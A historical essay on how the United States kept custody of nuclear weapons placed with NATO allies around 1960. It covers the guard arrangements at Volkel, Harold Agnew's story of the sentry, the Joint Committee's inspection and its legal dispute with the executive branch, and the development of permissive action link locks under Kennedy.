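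### The custodial unit at Volkel

*Nukleare Teilhabe* (2021), a notice of newly declassified documents from the German research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung, reports that the Netherlands first accepted American nuclear weapons shortly after signing a secret stockpile agreement in January 1960. General Norstad, then SACEUR, visited Volkel on 29 March 1961. He told his hosts that he mainly wanted to know how the "R-hour" message, the order releasing nuclear weapons, would reach the base, and what prevented anyone from releasing a weapon without authority. Major Williams, an officer on his staff, wrote a memorandum about the visit a week later. Censors have cut it heavily, but it still describes closely how a custodial unit worked.

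The unit's commander, an American major named Desreslers, had 5 officers and 46 airmen to cover both the storage area and the place where the alert aircraft stood, at all hours. If they worked in four shifts, only about a dozen would have been on duty at a time, and probably not all were guards. Fair (2013), in *SrA D. Fair, United States Air Force*, recalled that the American squadron he joined at a West German fighter-bomber base in 1984 was also small and included munitions maintainers and support staff as well as security troops.

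Desreslers said he was "entirely dependent upon the Base" for something the censors have removed. If he meant guards, the Americans were relying on Dutch troops who would presumably follow Dutch orders in a dispute between the two countries. If he meant communications, the Dutch controlled the line that would carry a release order or a call for help. Either kind of dependence would have mattered if the threat came from the host, though not much if it came from a Soviet saboteur.

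The American officer on duty carried an envelope in a plastic wrapper, which protected it from wear and would show at once if anyone had tried to open it. At the end of his shift he passed the envelope to the next duty officer, so it never left the alert area. The description of its contents is missing, but the precautions would make sense if it held codes for checking that a release order was genuine. Someone who secretly copied such codes could have sent the custodians a false order. The wrapper would have revealed the copying, but it could not have stopped a pilot from taking off without any order.

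Desreslers also told Norstad that nobody could be alone in the storage area or near the alert aircraft. One kind of person always had to accompany another, but censors removed both descriptions, so it is unclear whether every pair included an American. The rule makes it hard for one person to tamper with a bomb. It protects much less against two people who agree to do so, and two members of the same air force under the same orders might well agree.

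The bomb had its own safeguard. Squadron Leader Bosch, who briefed Norstad on the alert aircraft, explained that the bomb was not armed, and could not leave the aircraft, until someone carried out a particular step. The details of who did this and how are again missing. If an American had to do it on the ground, a pilot who left without permission could not have dropped the bomb. If the pilot could do it from the cockpit, it protected against little besides accidents. Wiesner's alarm suggests that he did not think the step was much of a barrier.

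Custody would probably have become harder in a crisis. During an alert, crews would load the rest of the aircraft in what the base called its Yankee area, near the bomb store. If the alert lasted a long time, they would move those aircraft to a neighbouring Orange area, which would become a second alert site. With enough warning, one squadron would disperse to a place 20 kilometres away. Unless reinforcements came, the same 51 Americans who had watched a few loaded aircraft might have to watch a dozen or more, possibly at several sites.

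Norstad was more concerned with the people who gave the orders. He wanted a "double check" on each person issuing a command, including himself, and said two generals were keeping an eye on him at his headquarters. He said the military had to introduce these checks itself, or "our political masters will do it for us", perhaps with delays that would make the system ineffective. His double check would have made a false or reckless order less likely but, like the envelope, did not address someone acting without an order.

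Adding a second person also helps less if each relies on the other. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a textbook on security engineering, gives an American example from 2007. An aircraft flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six missiles that mistakenly carried live warheads, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours. The people responsible should have checked the missiles at five points, from the storage area to the navigator's inspection before take-off, but they used an out-of-date schedule, skipped steps or looked in the wrong place. One crew did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown whether the warheads were real.

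### Agnew and the sentry

The best-known story about alert aircraft comes from Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who toured NATO bases with members of the Joint Committee. Garwin (2015), in *Harold M. Agnew*, dates the tour to November and December 1960.

Agnew told the story in an October 2005 interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. He remembered four allied aircraft on a runway, carrying Mark 7 bombs on five-minute alert, and one American soldier, eighteen or nineteen years old, with a rifle. The soldier told Agnew that his job was to guard the weapon. Agnew asked what the soldier would do if the four pilots came out and got into their aircraft, and whether he would shoot something. Agnew did not give the soldier's answer in the interview. He called the arrangement ridiculous and described the report he wrote when he got home, which led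 to work on a coded lock for the bombs.

Agnew also recounted his advice to shoot the bomb in *Always/Never*, a documentary that the Sandia weapons laboratory completed in 2010. He recalled that the soldier was unsure what to do, so Agnew told him to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it". Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, places the conversation in West Germany in late 1960. Agnew did not name the country in the film, but he remembered Iron Crosses on the aircraft.

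In the neater version that people usually repeat, the sentry says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, a blog post about a conference where Agnew told the story, reproduces such an account. Its narrator concedes that "the exact details are hazy" and leaves open whether the aircraft was German or Turkish. Almost the same passage opens *Nuclear Command and Control*, which credits it to Wiesner, reporting to Kennedy after the Cuban missile crisis. That would be about two years after the tour. The wording is so similar that the two passages must come from one text, and they do not count as separate testimony.

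Garwin, a physicist who had known Agnew since graduate school, gave another version, in which the lone soldier stood at the end of the runway with an automatic rifle and was supposed to shoot to stop any aircraft from taking off with an American warhead. This difference matters more than the disagreement over the country, because Garwin's soldier had clear orders and stood where he could carry them out, whereas Agnew's had apparently never been given a plan.

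The core of the story is probably true. Wiesner described a very similar scene within three months of the tour, although with two aircraft instead of four. But his account may not be independent, because Garwin reports that Representative Chet Holifield arranged for Agnew to meet Wiesner. The only source for the advice about shooting the bomb seems to be Agnew's recollection decades later.

The advice was still sensible. Shooting one pilot would have left a working bomb on a working aircraft, with other pilots nearby. Shooting the bomb might well have disabled it, and was unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion, because that requires the explosive around the core to go off symmetrically. At worst, the bullet might have set off the explosive at one point. Agnew was responsible for tests of that kind of accident in 1960 and 1961, and he later defined the safety standard, under which a detonation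 at one point must release less nuclear energy than four pounds of high explosive would. The Mark 7 was older than the standard, though, and its ordinary explosive could have killed the sentry.

### What the guard could do

A soldier standing next to the aircraft could easily have seen a take-off begin, but it would have been harder for him to know whether anyone had authorized it. Pilots on alert are supposed to run to their aircraft when the alarm sounds, so the first minute of a theft could look the same as the first minute of a drill or a war. The soldier needed word from the officer at the telephone, and he had less than five minutes to get it.

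The guard could also easily have missed a fault in the bomb itself. Garwin recounts that Agnew's party found a bomb with a safety wire that someone had pulled out and only partly pushed back in. The wire was supposed to stop a small propeller from turning in the airstream and arming the bomb while it was still under the wing.

A report to higher command would probably have come too late to keep the aircraft on the ground, but there was more time after take-off. The aircraft at Volkel had a range of 317 nautical miles flying entirely at low level, which a jet of that period would cover in roughly three quarters of an hour. They could reach targets east of Warsaw by flying part of the way at high altitude. During the flight, commanders could order the pilot back, send fighters after him or warn the other side. All of this depended on fast communications, and Wiesner told Acheson that messages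 took four hours at another place in the NATO area.

The soldier might have delayed the aircraft by blocking its path. Norstad saw one alert site protected by heavy metal gates set in concrete, but it may not have been Volkel, because the part of Williams's memorandum that mentions the gates names officers from other commands. If the aircraft had to pass through the gates and Americans controlled them, they were a better obstacle than a man with a rifle. But delay is useful only when help is on its way, and the nearest Americans were a few members of a small detachment on a base full of allied troops, which Agnew called "the enemy base" in the 2005 interview.

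Whether the soldier could prevent a take-off depended on who initiated it. Garwin had in mind a rogue German pilot who decided to start an attack by himself. The soldier had a fair chance of stopping him, because the soldier had a rifle, the pilot would be sitting in a cockpit, and any allied guards nearby had good reason to help. If the order came from the ally's own commanders, those guards and everyone else on the base would be against the lone American. He could shoot at the bombs if he was quick and had decided beforehand to do it, but otherwise he could do little to stop the take-off.

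Even a guard who could only watch had some value. To take the bombs, an ally would have had to push aside or shoot an American soldier, which it could not have passed off as a misunderstanding. A government that expected to keep depending on the United States would have thought hard before doing that. But it might not have hesitated if it believed its country was about to be overrun, which was when an ally was most likely to want the bombs.

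By late 1965 the Americans had strengthened the guard. At least two American sentries now watched each armed aircraft, and an allied pilot needed their approval to enter the cockpit, according to the report the N.Z. Press Association carried. Its sources said American control had at times existed "more in principle than in fact".

The cockpit rule was probably the more useful of the two changes, because sentries no longer had to guess what a pilot running to an aircraft intended. Anyone who climbed in without approval had broken the rule. Two sentries were harder to surprise or win over than one, but they could still do very little against a whole base. By then the United States was also fitting coded locks, which could keep a bomb from working even after the aircraft had taken off.

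## The 1960 congressional inspection and the dispute over whether custody was real

Agnew met the sentry while travelling with members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who toured nuclear sites in Europe in November and December 1960. Holifield led the group of four representatives and a senator, and a member of the Atomic Energy Commission went with them. They inspected 15 installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In February 1961 the committee members sent the new president, John F. Kennedy, a top-secret report that called American custody of the weapons fictional and questioned whether the arrangements were legal.

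The members had suspected this before they left, and at least one State Department official thought they had found what they hoped to find. But Major Williams, who worked for Norstad and had no reason to help the committee, described much the same situation at Volkel, where a small custodial unit depended on its hosts.

The committee's grievance went back to 1958, when the Defense Department asked Congress to loosen the Atomic Energy Act. Its witnesses promised that American custodians would keep the nuclear parts of weapons separate from allied aircraft and missiles. Committee members passed this assurance on to the House and Senate, which had to vote without seeing most of the secret details. Ramey described the committee as a guarantor that had to check afterwards that the executive branch was doing what it had promised, which he called "keeping faith" with Congress. Placing warheads on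 Thor missiles and bombs under allied fighter-bombers broke that promise, whether or not the Act allowed it.

### The Genie proposal

The dispute came to a head over Genie, an American air-to-air rocket with a nuclear warhead. The Eisenhower administration wanted to put Genies on the Royal Air Force's Lightning interceptors. The rocket would be useful against an imminent attack only if it was in the air before the attack began, but no American guard could fly with it.

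Calhoun (1959), in *Proposal To Provide UK Air Defense Forces with Atomic Weapons*, forwarded a record of how government lawyers explained the plan to the Justice Department that October. American control would have worked in three stages:

1. While the rocket was on the ground, the United States would own it, keep custody of it and have the right to remove or destroy it.
2. Before an armed aircraft could take off, the US commander in Europe had to agree to the declaration of an air alert.
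3. Before the pilot could fire, the commander or his representative had to agree that the target was hostile.

The lawyers called the arrangement after take-off "control without physical custody". In practice this presumably meant that an American officer would give or refuse permission by radio. The lawyers admitted that this differed from the rule for other weapons, which was full American custody until firing. Even so, the Defense Department's general counsel and the State Department's legal adviser considered the plan lawful and within the president's constitutional powers. They did not ask Deputy Attorney General Lawrence Walsh for an opinion, and he did not offer one.

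The administration kept the proposed agreement secret, partly so that other allies would not learn how closely it was working with the British. It also wanted to avoid trouble in London from the Conservative right and the Labour left.

At a closed hearing on 2 February 1960, Livingston Merchant of the State Department defended the plan. He stressed that Britain was responsible for all the air defence of the United Kingdom, including the protection of American forces there. The committee asked whether the president could give up physical control of a weapon before an enemy had actually fired on allied forces or territory. It also asked how far the United States still possessed a weapon attached to an allied aircraft. The Department of Defense history records three answers, which emerged over the following months:

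| | Armed allied aircraft on the ground | Armed allied aircraft in the air before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Anderson | Joint possession, which required a change in the law | Joint possession, which required a change in the law |
| Representative Holifield | Nearly as good as a soldier guarding a bunker | Custody lost, and the president had no power to allow it |
| State and Defense Departments | American custody | Lawful under agreed rules once an attack was imminent |

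Holifield's position made practical sense, because a guard beside a parked aircraft can at least try to stop it. He seems to have become stricter after he saw the alert sites. By 1962 he was calling the armed aircraft a harder case than the missiles and saying that actual possession of some weapons had in effect passed to the allies.

A story about the closed hearing appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning, and reporters asked Eisenhower about giving nuclear weapons to allies. That afternoon Anderson said in a statement that Congress had "a right to assume" any sharing plan would follow the law unless the president asked to change it. A week later Holifield told the House that there had been an "erosion of civilian control", which he blamed partly on steady military pressure and partly on the growing number and variety of weapons. Ramey complained that the executive branch classified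 the arrangements while someone in it leaked the parts that helped its case, so committee members who followed the rules could not answer properly.

The committee opposed the Genie plan so strongly that the administration set it aside, and it lapsed in the summer of 1960 for lack of money. So nobody settled whether "control without physical custody" was legal. That autumn the committee authorized the inspection.

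### What the inspectors asked for

Many of the report's practical demands would have made the custodians less dependent on the ally whose weapons they were guarding:

- At least two American guards should accompany each weapon in transit, whatever the host government provided.
- The custodians should always have American vehicles available to evacuate warheads in an emergency.
- They should have their own means of destroying warheads if they could not move them.
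- The United States and NATO should have two complete and separate communications networks, so that political indecision in an emergency could not change the signals.
- More Americans should be trained to deal with nuclear accidents.
- The custodians should protect weapons from radiography, which could reveal a bomb's design to someone who never took it away.

American rules made the ally responsible for defending the weapons against enemy troops, saboteurs and paramilitary forces. This was reasonable while the ally was friendly and its government was in control. But the committee also worried about a coup, which Holifield later called a "Colonel's Revolt". In a coup, the guards, lorries and telephones that the custodians had borrowed might be controlled by the people trying to seize the weapons.

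At one base the inspectors found that the Americans relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad's headquarters in Paris. Whoever controlled the exchange could have cut the custodians off from release orders, evacuation orders and help. An American guard without instructions from his government would have had to decide for himself what to do, and the ally could have controlled what information reached him.

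Evacuation and destruction were meant for cases where guarding a weapon had failed. A custodian who could drive a warhead away or wreck it in time could keep it out of other hands even if he lost the base. Without those options, he had to win any fight over it. The executive branch had recognized this for Genie, since its proposal reserved an American right to evacuate and destroy the rockets. The committee wanted the custodians to have the equipment to do it.

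The report also found that Congress could block agreements for cooperation, but that the terms on which allies would hold and use the weapons were mostly in stockpile agreements and arrangements between armed services, which did not go to Congress for approval. The United States had made stockpile agreements with some countries before it had agreements for cooperation with them. Of the weapons the inspectors saw under NATO's atomic strike plan, only the fighter-bombers were thought to need an agreement for cooperation before allied crews became operational, and only for the last two weeks of training.

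In every country they visited, the inspectors found that allied crews were receiving little or no Restricted Data, even where an agreement allowed it and Washington had already sent the information to the ally's government. Congress had fought for a veto over such exchanges, but the crews were apparently managing without the information. The committee asked whether the delay was harming the crews' ability to operate, and whether the 1958 amendment on sharing such data had been necessary.

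The committee was particularly angry that it had not been told about the alert aircraft. According to its report, as quoted in the Department of Defense history, SACEUR decided in January 1960 to arm allied aircraft and missiles on alert with complete nuclear weapons, and the procedures took effect in July. The committee argued that the department had a legal duty to report such a change without being asked. It wanted agreements between governments, which Congress could review, to set the basic rules on custody and possession, with any secret details in classified annexes.

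### Six ways to hold a weapon

The report did not simply ask the administration to take the weapons back. It offered six possible arrangements, roughly in order of decreasing American control:

1. The United States would have complete possession and custody.
2. Americans would keep the warhead, or its nuclear part, separate from the aircraft or missile, as Congress had expected in 1958.
3. The existing "fictional" custody would continue, with elements of joint possession between the United States and the host.
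4. The United States and NATO would openly share possession, using multinational NATO units.
5. The United States would transfer the weapons, or control of them, to an independent NATO force.
6. The United States would transfer weapons to individual allies, on terms that differed from country to country.

Separating the warheads again would have satisfied the law but reduced readiness. Open joint possession would have preserved readiness, but Congress would have had to change the law, as it would for any transfer to NATO or to individual allies. Continuing the existing arrangement was attractive because it preserved readiness and required nothing from Congress. The United States in effect chose this and then tried to make its custody more real.

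The committee also saw risks in tighter control. Its report warned that NATO troops who had to wait for SACEUR's permission to use tactical nuclear weapons might be overrun at the border by conventionally armed opponents. Some members worried that allies could stop the United States from using weapons it wanted to use. To reduce the danger at the border, they favored stronger conventional forces, which would make early use of nuclear weapons less necessary.

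### Custody and possession

At a closed hearing on 18 September 1962, shortly before General Lemnitzer left to become SACEUR, Holifield told him, "Nowhere in the Act is the term custody used or defined" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). Holifield stressed that the Act instead uses the terms transfer and possession. He thought that custody, as the armed forces practised it, contradicted American possession.

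The Department of Defense history also says that the word "custody" does not appear in the Act. It suggests that Dulles first used the word when he offered warheads to NATO in December 1957. He can only have been the first to apply it to weapons meant for allies, because the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed forces had used the word in their own disputes since the 1940s. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough American control over access that nobody could obtain a weapon, or information about it, without authorization except by "an act of force". The history notes that the definition did not specify how much force.

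The headquarters' definition changed the legal question from who physically had a bomb to what someone would have to do to take it. A single soldier beside an aircraft was enough for custody, because pushing him aside would be an act of force. A locked bunker with thirty guards also qualified, although it offered far more protection. Officials could therefore say truthfully that the United States had custody of the bombs on alert without saying whether it could stop someone from taking them.

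The executive branch had already used the word "custody" this loosely at home. In *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, Belk sent McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, a 1961 paper that traced the change. In 1955 Eisenhower had ordered the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to keep custody of the more powerful weapons sent to military bases. The following year the commission agreed to exercise that custody through designated military officers and to let the forces load complete weapons on aircraft. By 1961 the commission had custody of less than a tenth of the stockpile. Ramey wrote that "fictions" about custody had grown up between the commission and the Defense Department, and asked whether the United States was now applying them to foreign countries.

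The Defense Department had a serious argument for its looser standard. The stockpile was meant to let allies use American weapons in time to defend themselves, and the department thought properly trained allied forces should be about as ready as American ones. Perfect custody would be useless if Soviet bombs destroyed the weapons before the custodians could release them.

The department did not propose to relax custody for all weapons. For slower weapons such as Honest John missiles, the custodians still held back a vital part until they had authenticated an order to fire. Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles had to stand ready on their launchers, so the custodians kept the motor igniters and arming plugs and controlled the firing console. The general rule was to remove an essential part unless doing so would grossly impair readiness, so the weapons that had to be ready fastest could have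 the weakest physical protection.

The department had not set minimum standards for custody of these quick-reaction weapons, and the commanders who needed them ready designed the arrangements. Officials maintained that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense then examined the plans in minute detail. But the Department of Defense history lists several arrangements that had gone ahead without the secretary's specific approval, including the plan for armed allied fighter-bombers.

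Anderson proposed changing the law. His draft would have allowed some joint possession with Congress's approval. It would also have let the Defense Department transfer weapons to allies after a war began or the president publicly declared a national emergency, which would have filled the Act's gap on wartime handovers. The State Department rejected such legislation in a letter of 28 December 1960, arguing that it would limit American freedom of action. As long as the law did not define custody, the administration could adjust the term's meaning as weapons and alliances changed.

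Holifield accepted that operational needs might justify a change, but wanted Congress to make it openly. He told Lemnitzer that "for all practical purposes" custody had passed to friendly nations at the sites he visited, leaving "just a token custody on our part". He said that most members of Congress believed the executive branch was following the law, but that the law was "being avoided and evaded".

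The committee had the better reading of the statute. The Act bans foreign possession, and it is hard to explain how an allied air force with an American bomb bolted to its aircraft does not at least share possession. Readiness was a reason for the United States to want such an arrangement, but it did not mean that Congress had permitted it. The committee weakened its own position by keeping the matter secret. Holifield assured Lemnitzer that it had not publicized the report, so the colleagues he worried about misleading still did not know. The committee could delay plans and embarrass witnesses in private, but it did not get the executive branch to ask for a new law.

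### Who inspects the custodian

The State Department had negotiated the stockpile agreements without seeing how custody worked at the bases. It had nevertheless assured the Soviet Union in diplomatic notes that the United States had exclusive custody of the weapons.

The official whom Norstad kept away from the allied sites in the summer of 1960 was John Millar, who was responsible for atomic stockpiles. Merchant had asked the Defense Department in June to arrange his visits. The letters in the State Department's *John Millar's Trip to Visit NATO Atomic Stockpile Sites* (1960) contain the arguments on both sides. Raymond Thurston, a State Department officer at Norstad's headquarters, took the general's side in a long letter to Merchant on 20 July. He made several arguments:

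- American custodians for allied forces worked inside allied bases, where their hosts would notice visiting officials and wonder why they had come.
- Only the military could know what was happening from day to day, so the State Department could not supervise properly without a constant flow of information.
- If one civilian agency began inspecting, others would want to follow, including the Joint Committee's staff.
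- Norstad was already accountable through the American chain of command to the president and to Congress.

Norstad did not object to visits to weapons meant for American forces, and Thurston believed that Millar had gone on to Italy to see some. Millar would have learned there how Americans stored a bomb, but little about whether a custodian could restrain an ally, because no ally was meant to use those weapons.

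Merchant had explained his position to Thurston on 11 July. He accepted that the Defense Department should design and run the arrangements. But his own department had signed the agreements and had to defend them to other governments, so it needed to judge for itself whether the arrangements were legal and sensible. He thought nothing could replace seeing the sites, and that asking the Pentagon was not enough because officers there often left the details to commanders in the field.

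Thurston was right that an occasional visitor cannot supervise daily practice. But a few weeks of visits by Holifield's group produced more information than the State Department had obtained in months of asking. The Defense Department sent Norstad's general regulations to the State Department late in 1960, but they gave a less detailed picture than the committee's report.

Norstad's role made outside inspection more valuable. He had come up with the idea of the stockpile, recommended the agreements and needed the weapons ready for his war plans, but he also vouched for their custody. There is no sign that he was careless, and at Volkel he asked for a double check on himself. But readiness and custody competed, and Norstad, who was responsible for both, would normally be the first to be blamed if the weapons were late.

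By 28 February 1961 officials expected questions at a committee hearing the next day. A State Department paper set out three options:

1. Once the basic agreement with an ally was complete, the department could leave the matter alone and take no responsibility for custody in practice.
2. It could insist on seeing every document about custody that resembled a contract, to make sure that nobody had promised anything that would stop the United States from obeying its own law.
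3. It could supervise the programme generally and periodically visit a sample of sites.

The paper dismissed checking documents as little different from leaving the matter alone. The department could get the same result by telling the military to keep such promises out of its agreements, and neither step would show what the custodians were doing. The paper recommended visits, partly because the State Department was the last fully civilian agency still involved, and Congress and the public might not understand if it refused to oversee the military.

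The Pentagon had just suggested the reverse. In a letter of 17 February, General Herbert Loper wrote that the military commanders were responsible for custody overseas, and he proposed reconsidering a joint State and Defense tour. Norstad was less firm than Loper implied. He wanted Washington to decide whether anyone should inspect the sites and, if so, who and how.

By July 1961, Washington had still not settled the State Department's role, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a reprint of the National Security Archive's notes on declassified documents. The Joint Chiefs had by then written a paper concluding that custody, control and security were all satisfactory. The paper left John Pender, a State Department lawyer, with the impression that units in the field would use their weapons as they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

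That autumn a task force under General Earle Partridge reviewed nuclear controls during the Berlin crisis. It found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the group had not concentrated on weapon security and that the Defense Department should study it further.

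### More warheads and better custodians

The United States largely paused the supply of new warheads for allied forces when Kennedy took office in January 1961, soon after the inspection. Officials studied custody and protection during the pause but ended it before every remedy was in place.

*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting on 1 May at which Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, explained the decision to resume. According to the record, about 500 warheads had been in Europe before the pause, and the administration now planned to add 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence. That would bring the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July.

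Gilpatric conceded that Washington had put "the cart before the horse". It had sold allies the aircraft and missiles first, and now felt committed to supplying the warheads. Holifield asked whether the committee would keep facing commitments it disliked but felt obliged to honour. Senator Henry Jackson thought that arming allied strike aircraft amounted to spreading nuclear weapons, and would make it harder to agree with Moscow not to spread them.

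Kennedy attached conditions. Turkish strike aircraft would get no warheads for the time being, and no American or allied aircraft on alert would carry two-stage weapons, the most powerful kind. He gave priority to fitting coded locks, but the new warheads would go to Europe before the locks were ready. When a committee staff member asked about explaining custody of the alert aircraft to the public, officials replied that they had explained it in general terms. They thought it undesirable to give more detail, at least until the locks had made American custody "more effective".

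When Lemnitzer appeared in September, Holifield reported that officials from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had recently inspected the sites with a member of the committee's staff and found security greatly improved. The armed forces were selecting and training custodians and maintenance crews more carefully, checking their backgrounds and considering their emotional stability. Lemnitzer said that work on better communications was well under way, and he expected the new systems not yet operating to be ready by the end of the year.

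Better custodians were less likely to make mistakes or help a thief, but they did not change who physically held a bomb on an allied aircraft. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had been on the 1960 tour, told Lemnitzer that local pressures could gradually weaken custody until there was "nothing much left but a paper". Lemnitzer told the committee that he saw a constant dilemma between keeping adequate control of the weapons and keeping them ready for use. He also said he would welcome the committee's visits to his new command.

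## Permissive action links: putting the authorization into the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. With a PAL on the bomb, the American guard at an alert site would no longer have needed to keep the aircraft on the ground.

### From Agnew's suggestion to a working lock

It is unclear who thought of the lock first. According to Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link*, there is evidence that Fred Iklé had the idea in 1957 or 1958 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, but he did not press for it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy claimed the credit.

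Holifield gave Lemnitzer the committee's version in September 1962, and the transcript survives as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962). In 1960 the committee had asked two consultants to look into coded locks: Harold Agnew and John Foster, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory who soon became its director. Holifield recalled that Agnew had suggested an electronic device, with Americans holding the master control, in case rebellious officers seized the weapons. When the inspectors came home, they discussed it with the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories started work immediately. Iklé may well have had the idea before Agnew, but the committee had seen the armed aircraft and could put the idea in a report to the president.

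By the summer of 1961, Marvin Stern, the Pentagon official who had told Acheson about the key on the wall, had proposed an "interlock" that would leave a weapon deployed but inert until someone with the "key" triggered it. State Department lawyers welcomed the proposal in a July memorandum, *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). They particularly liked an electronic version that someone, possibly the president, could operate from a distance, but that technology was still years away. A mechanical version was more practical. According to the notes that OpEdNews reprinted, it could prevent unauthorized use and make the weapons safer, but it would not stop commanders in the field from using them too early.

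The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought existing custody was satisfactory and were suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the established chain of command. An electronic lock could allow that, because a president who could open it remotely could also withhold a weapon without relying on his generals. In October, however, General Partridge's task force on nuclear controls concluded that locks would help prevent unauthorized use and that the commission and the Defense Department should give them priority.

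By the spring of 1962, two laboratories were designing locks to quite different requirements, as Taylor (1962) reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* after visiting both. Sandia had a simple combination lock, intended mainly to protect the Jupiter missiles from unauthorized use, which would be ready that autumn. Livermore was working on a much more ambitious system, meant to deal with an ally who seized a weapon, a deranged person who tried to fire one, a saboteur, and a thief who took the whole weapon away. The system would take several years to perfect, would need a special communications network to deliver the code in time, and could go only into new weapons.

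Taylor complained that the scientists were working on their own initiative and setting their own objectives. To do this work well, they needed to know how the locks should perform, which weapons to protect and how long they had. They also needed to know who in the chain of command would hold the code, which was not a technical question.

Officials at first called the device a "prescribed action link", and Holifield still used that name with Lemnitzer. "Permissive" apparently replaced it because it sounded less restrictive to the officers who would have to use the locks.

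### Wiesner's four objectives

On 29 May 1962 Wiesner sent Kennedy a review of the available locks. It is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), the order that Kennedy issued eight days later. Wiesner wrote that the choice of weapons to lock depended on what the president wanted the locks to achieve. He listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

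1. Protect the weapons from a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority during high tension or combat.
4. Ensure that nobody could use a weapon after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing precautions had met the first objective, at least in part, and that the locks would give "further and probably decisive protection". He left the second outside his review. For the third, he wrote that the locks "would certainly deter" unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons, a weaker claim than saying they would prevent it. He thought fully achieving the fourth would require further development, including a way to make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

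The first locks were therefore best suited to the threat that worried Garwin, a rogue pilot acting alone. They offered less protection against the threat that worried Holifield most, a group of officers who seized a base and had time to work on the weapons there. Wiesner admitted that the equipment left "something to be desired", but he thought it good enough for a crash programme because working hardware existed and production could begin almost at once.

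The Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock that required a preset number to open for aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would, as a stopgap, have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range weapons such as Honest John missiles and eight-inch shells, would be kept in special safes. The plan included no such protection for Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that might be close to the front line.

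### Five programmes and what they cost

The commission costed five programmes for Wiesner. Each one after the first added more weapons:

| Programme | Weapons with locks | Estimated completion | Total cost, $ million | Cost in fiscal year 1963, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert, four to a squadron | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
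| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including those British systems | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| IV | As III, plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except for American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| V | As IV, plus American systems based in Britain and bombs for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

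The first programme covered the weapons that had most alarmed the congressional inspectors, and it would have cost about an eighth as much as the fifth, which was the largest. Locking every weapon assigned to an ally would have cost $10.2 million. The other $13.2 million in the fifth programme, more than half its total, was for locking weapons that American forces would use themselves.

The fifth programme would cost about $250 million in today's money. Wiesner considered the costs small and thought all five programmes technically possible, so he told Kennedy that he could decide purely on policy. Kennedy chose the fifth. The White House ordered the secretary of defense to submit an installation schedule as early as possible, after consulting the secretary of state about the political problems of assigning weapons to both American and allied forces. It also ordered the Atomic Energy Commission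 to urgently research more advanced locks.

Wiesner wanted future weapons to have an improved electronic lock built into their circuits, so that a president would always have the option of using the lock. The stopgap locks on the older bombs showed that adding a lock to a finished bomb is much harder.

### What the lock changed

Before the locks, anyone with a working bomb and an aircraft to carry it could probably use it. The custodian's refusal mattered only if he could physically stop them. With a lock, an allied crew could keep the bomb on its aircraft for months without being able to use it. If the custodian did not know the code either, nobody could get it by threatening him.

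The lock also improved on a physical key, which had to be at the missile and could be left hanging on the wall, because a code can be kept hundreds of miles away until someone decides to send it.

The locks strengthened only the American half of the dual key. The ally gained no code of its own, because Kennedy's order did not provide for the host-country "Go" code that Wohlstetter had suggested.

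The locks did not settle the legal dispute over possession. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy wondered whether American control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". Pender, the State Department lawyer, noticed in 1961 that locking a bomb on an allied aircraft did not change where it was. In the notes reprinted by OpEdNews, he doubted that a lock would end the quarrel with the Joint Committee, because it could "not preclude seizure of, or unauthorized access to, the weapon". But he also thought it would probably remove the main reason for seizing one. This second point matters more in practice, because an ally that stole a locked bomb would risk its alliance with the United States for something it could not immediately use.

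Ukraine later possessed nuclear weapons it could not use. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the coded locks and the command system. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up in 1994, though the locks were not its only reason. Any lock is much less secure against a government with weapons scientists and no deadline than against a pilot with a few minutes. Officially, American locks only delay unauthorized use.

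### Who holds the code

A lock gives control to whoever holds the code. Wiesner wrote that someone "at any echelon of command" could hold it, down to the American custodial officer at the base. Kennedy's order did not specify who would hold the code, although that largely determined which of the four objectives the locks would meet.

If the custodial officer at an alert site has the code, the bomb is almost as ready as it was without the lock, because he can enter the code or pass it on as soon as a valid order arrives. A pilot acting alone cannot use the bomb. But if the base commander rebels, preventing unauthorized use depends on one American officer who knows the code and is surrounded by the commander's troops. The lock also doesn't stop the custodial officer from acting without orders.

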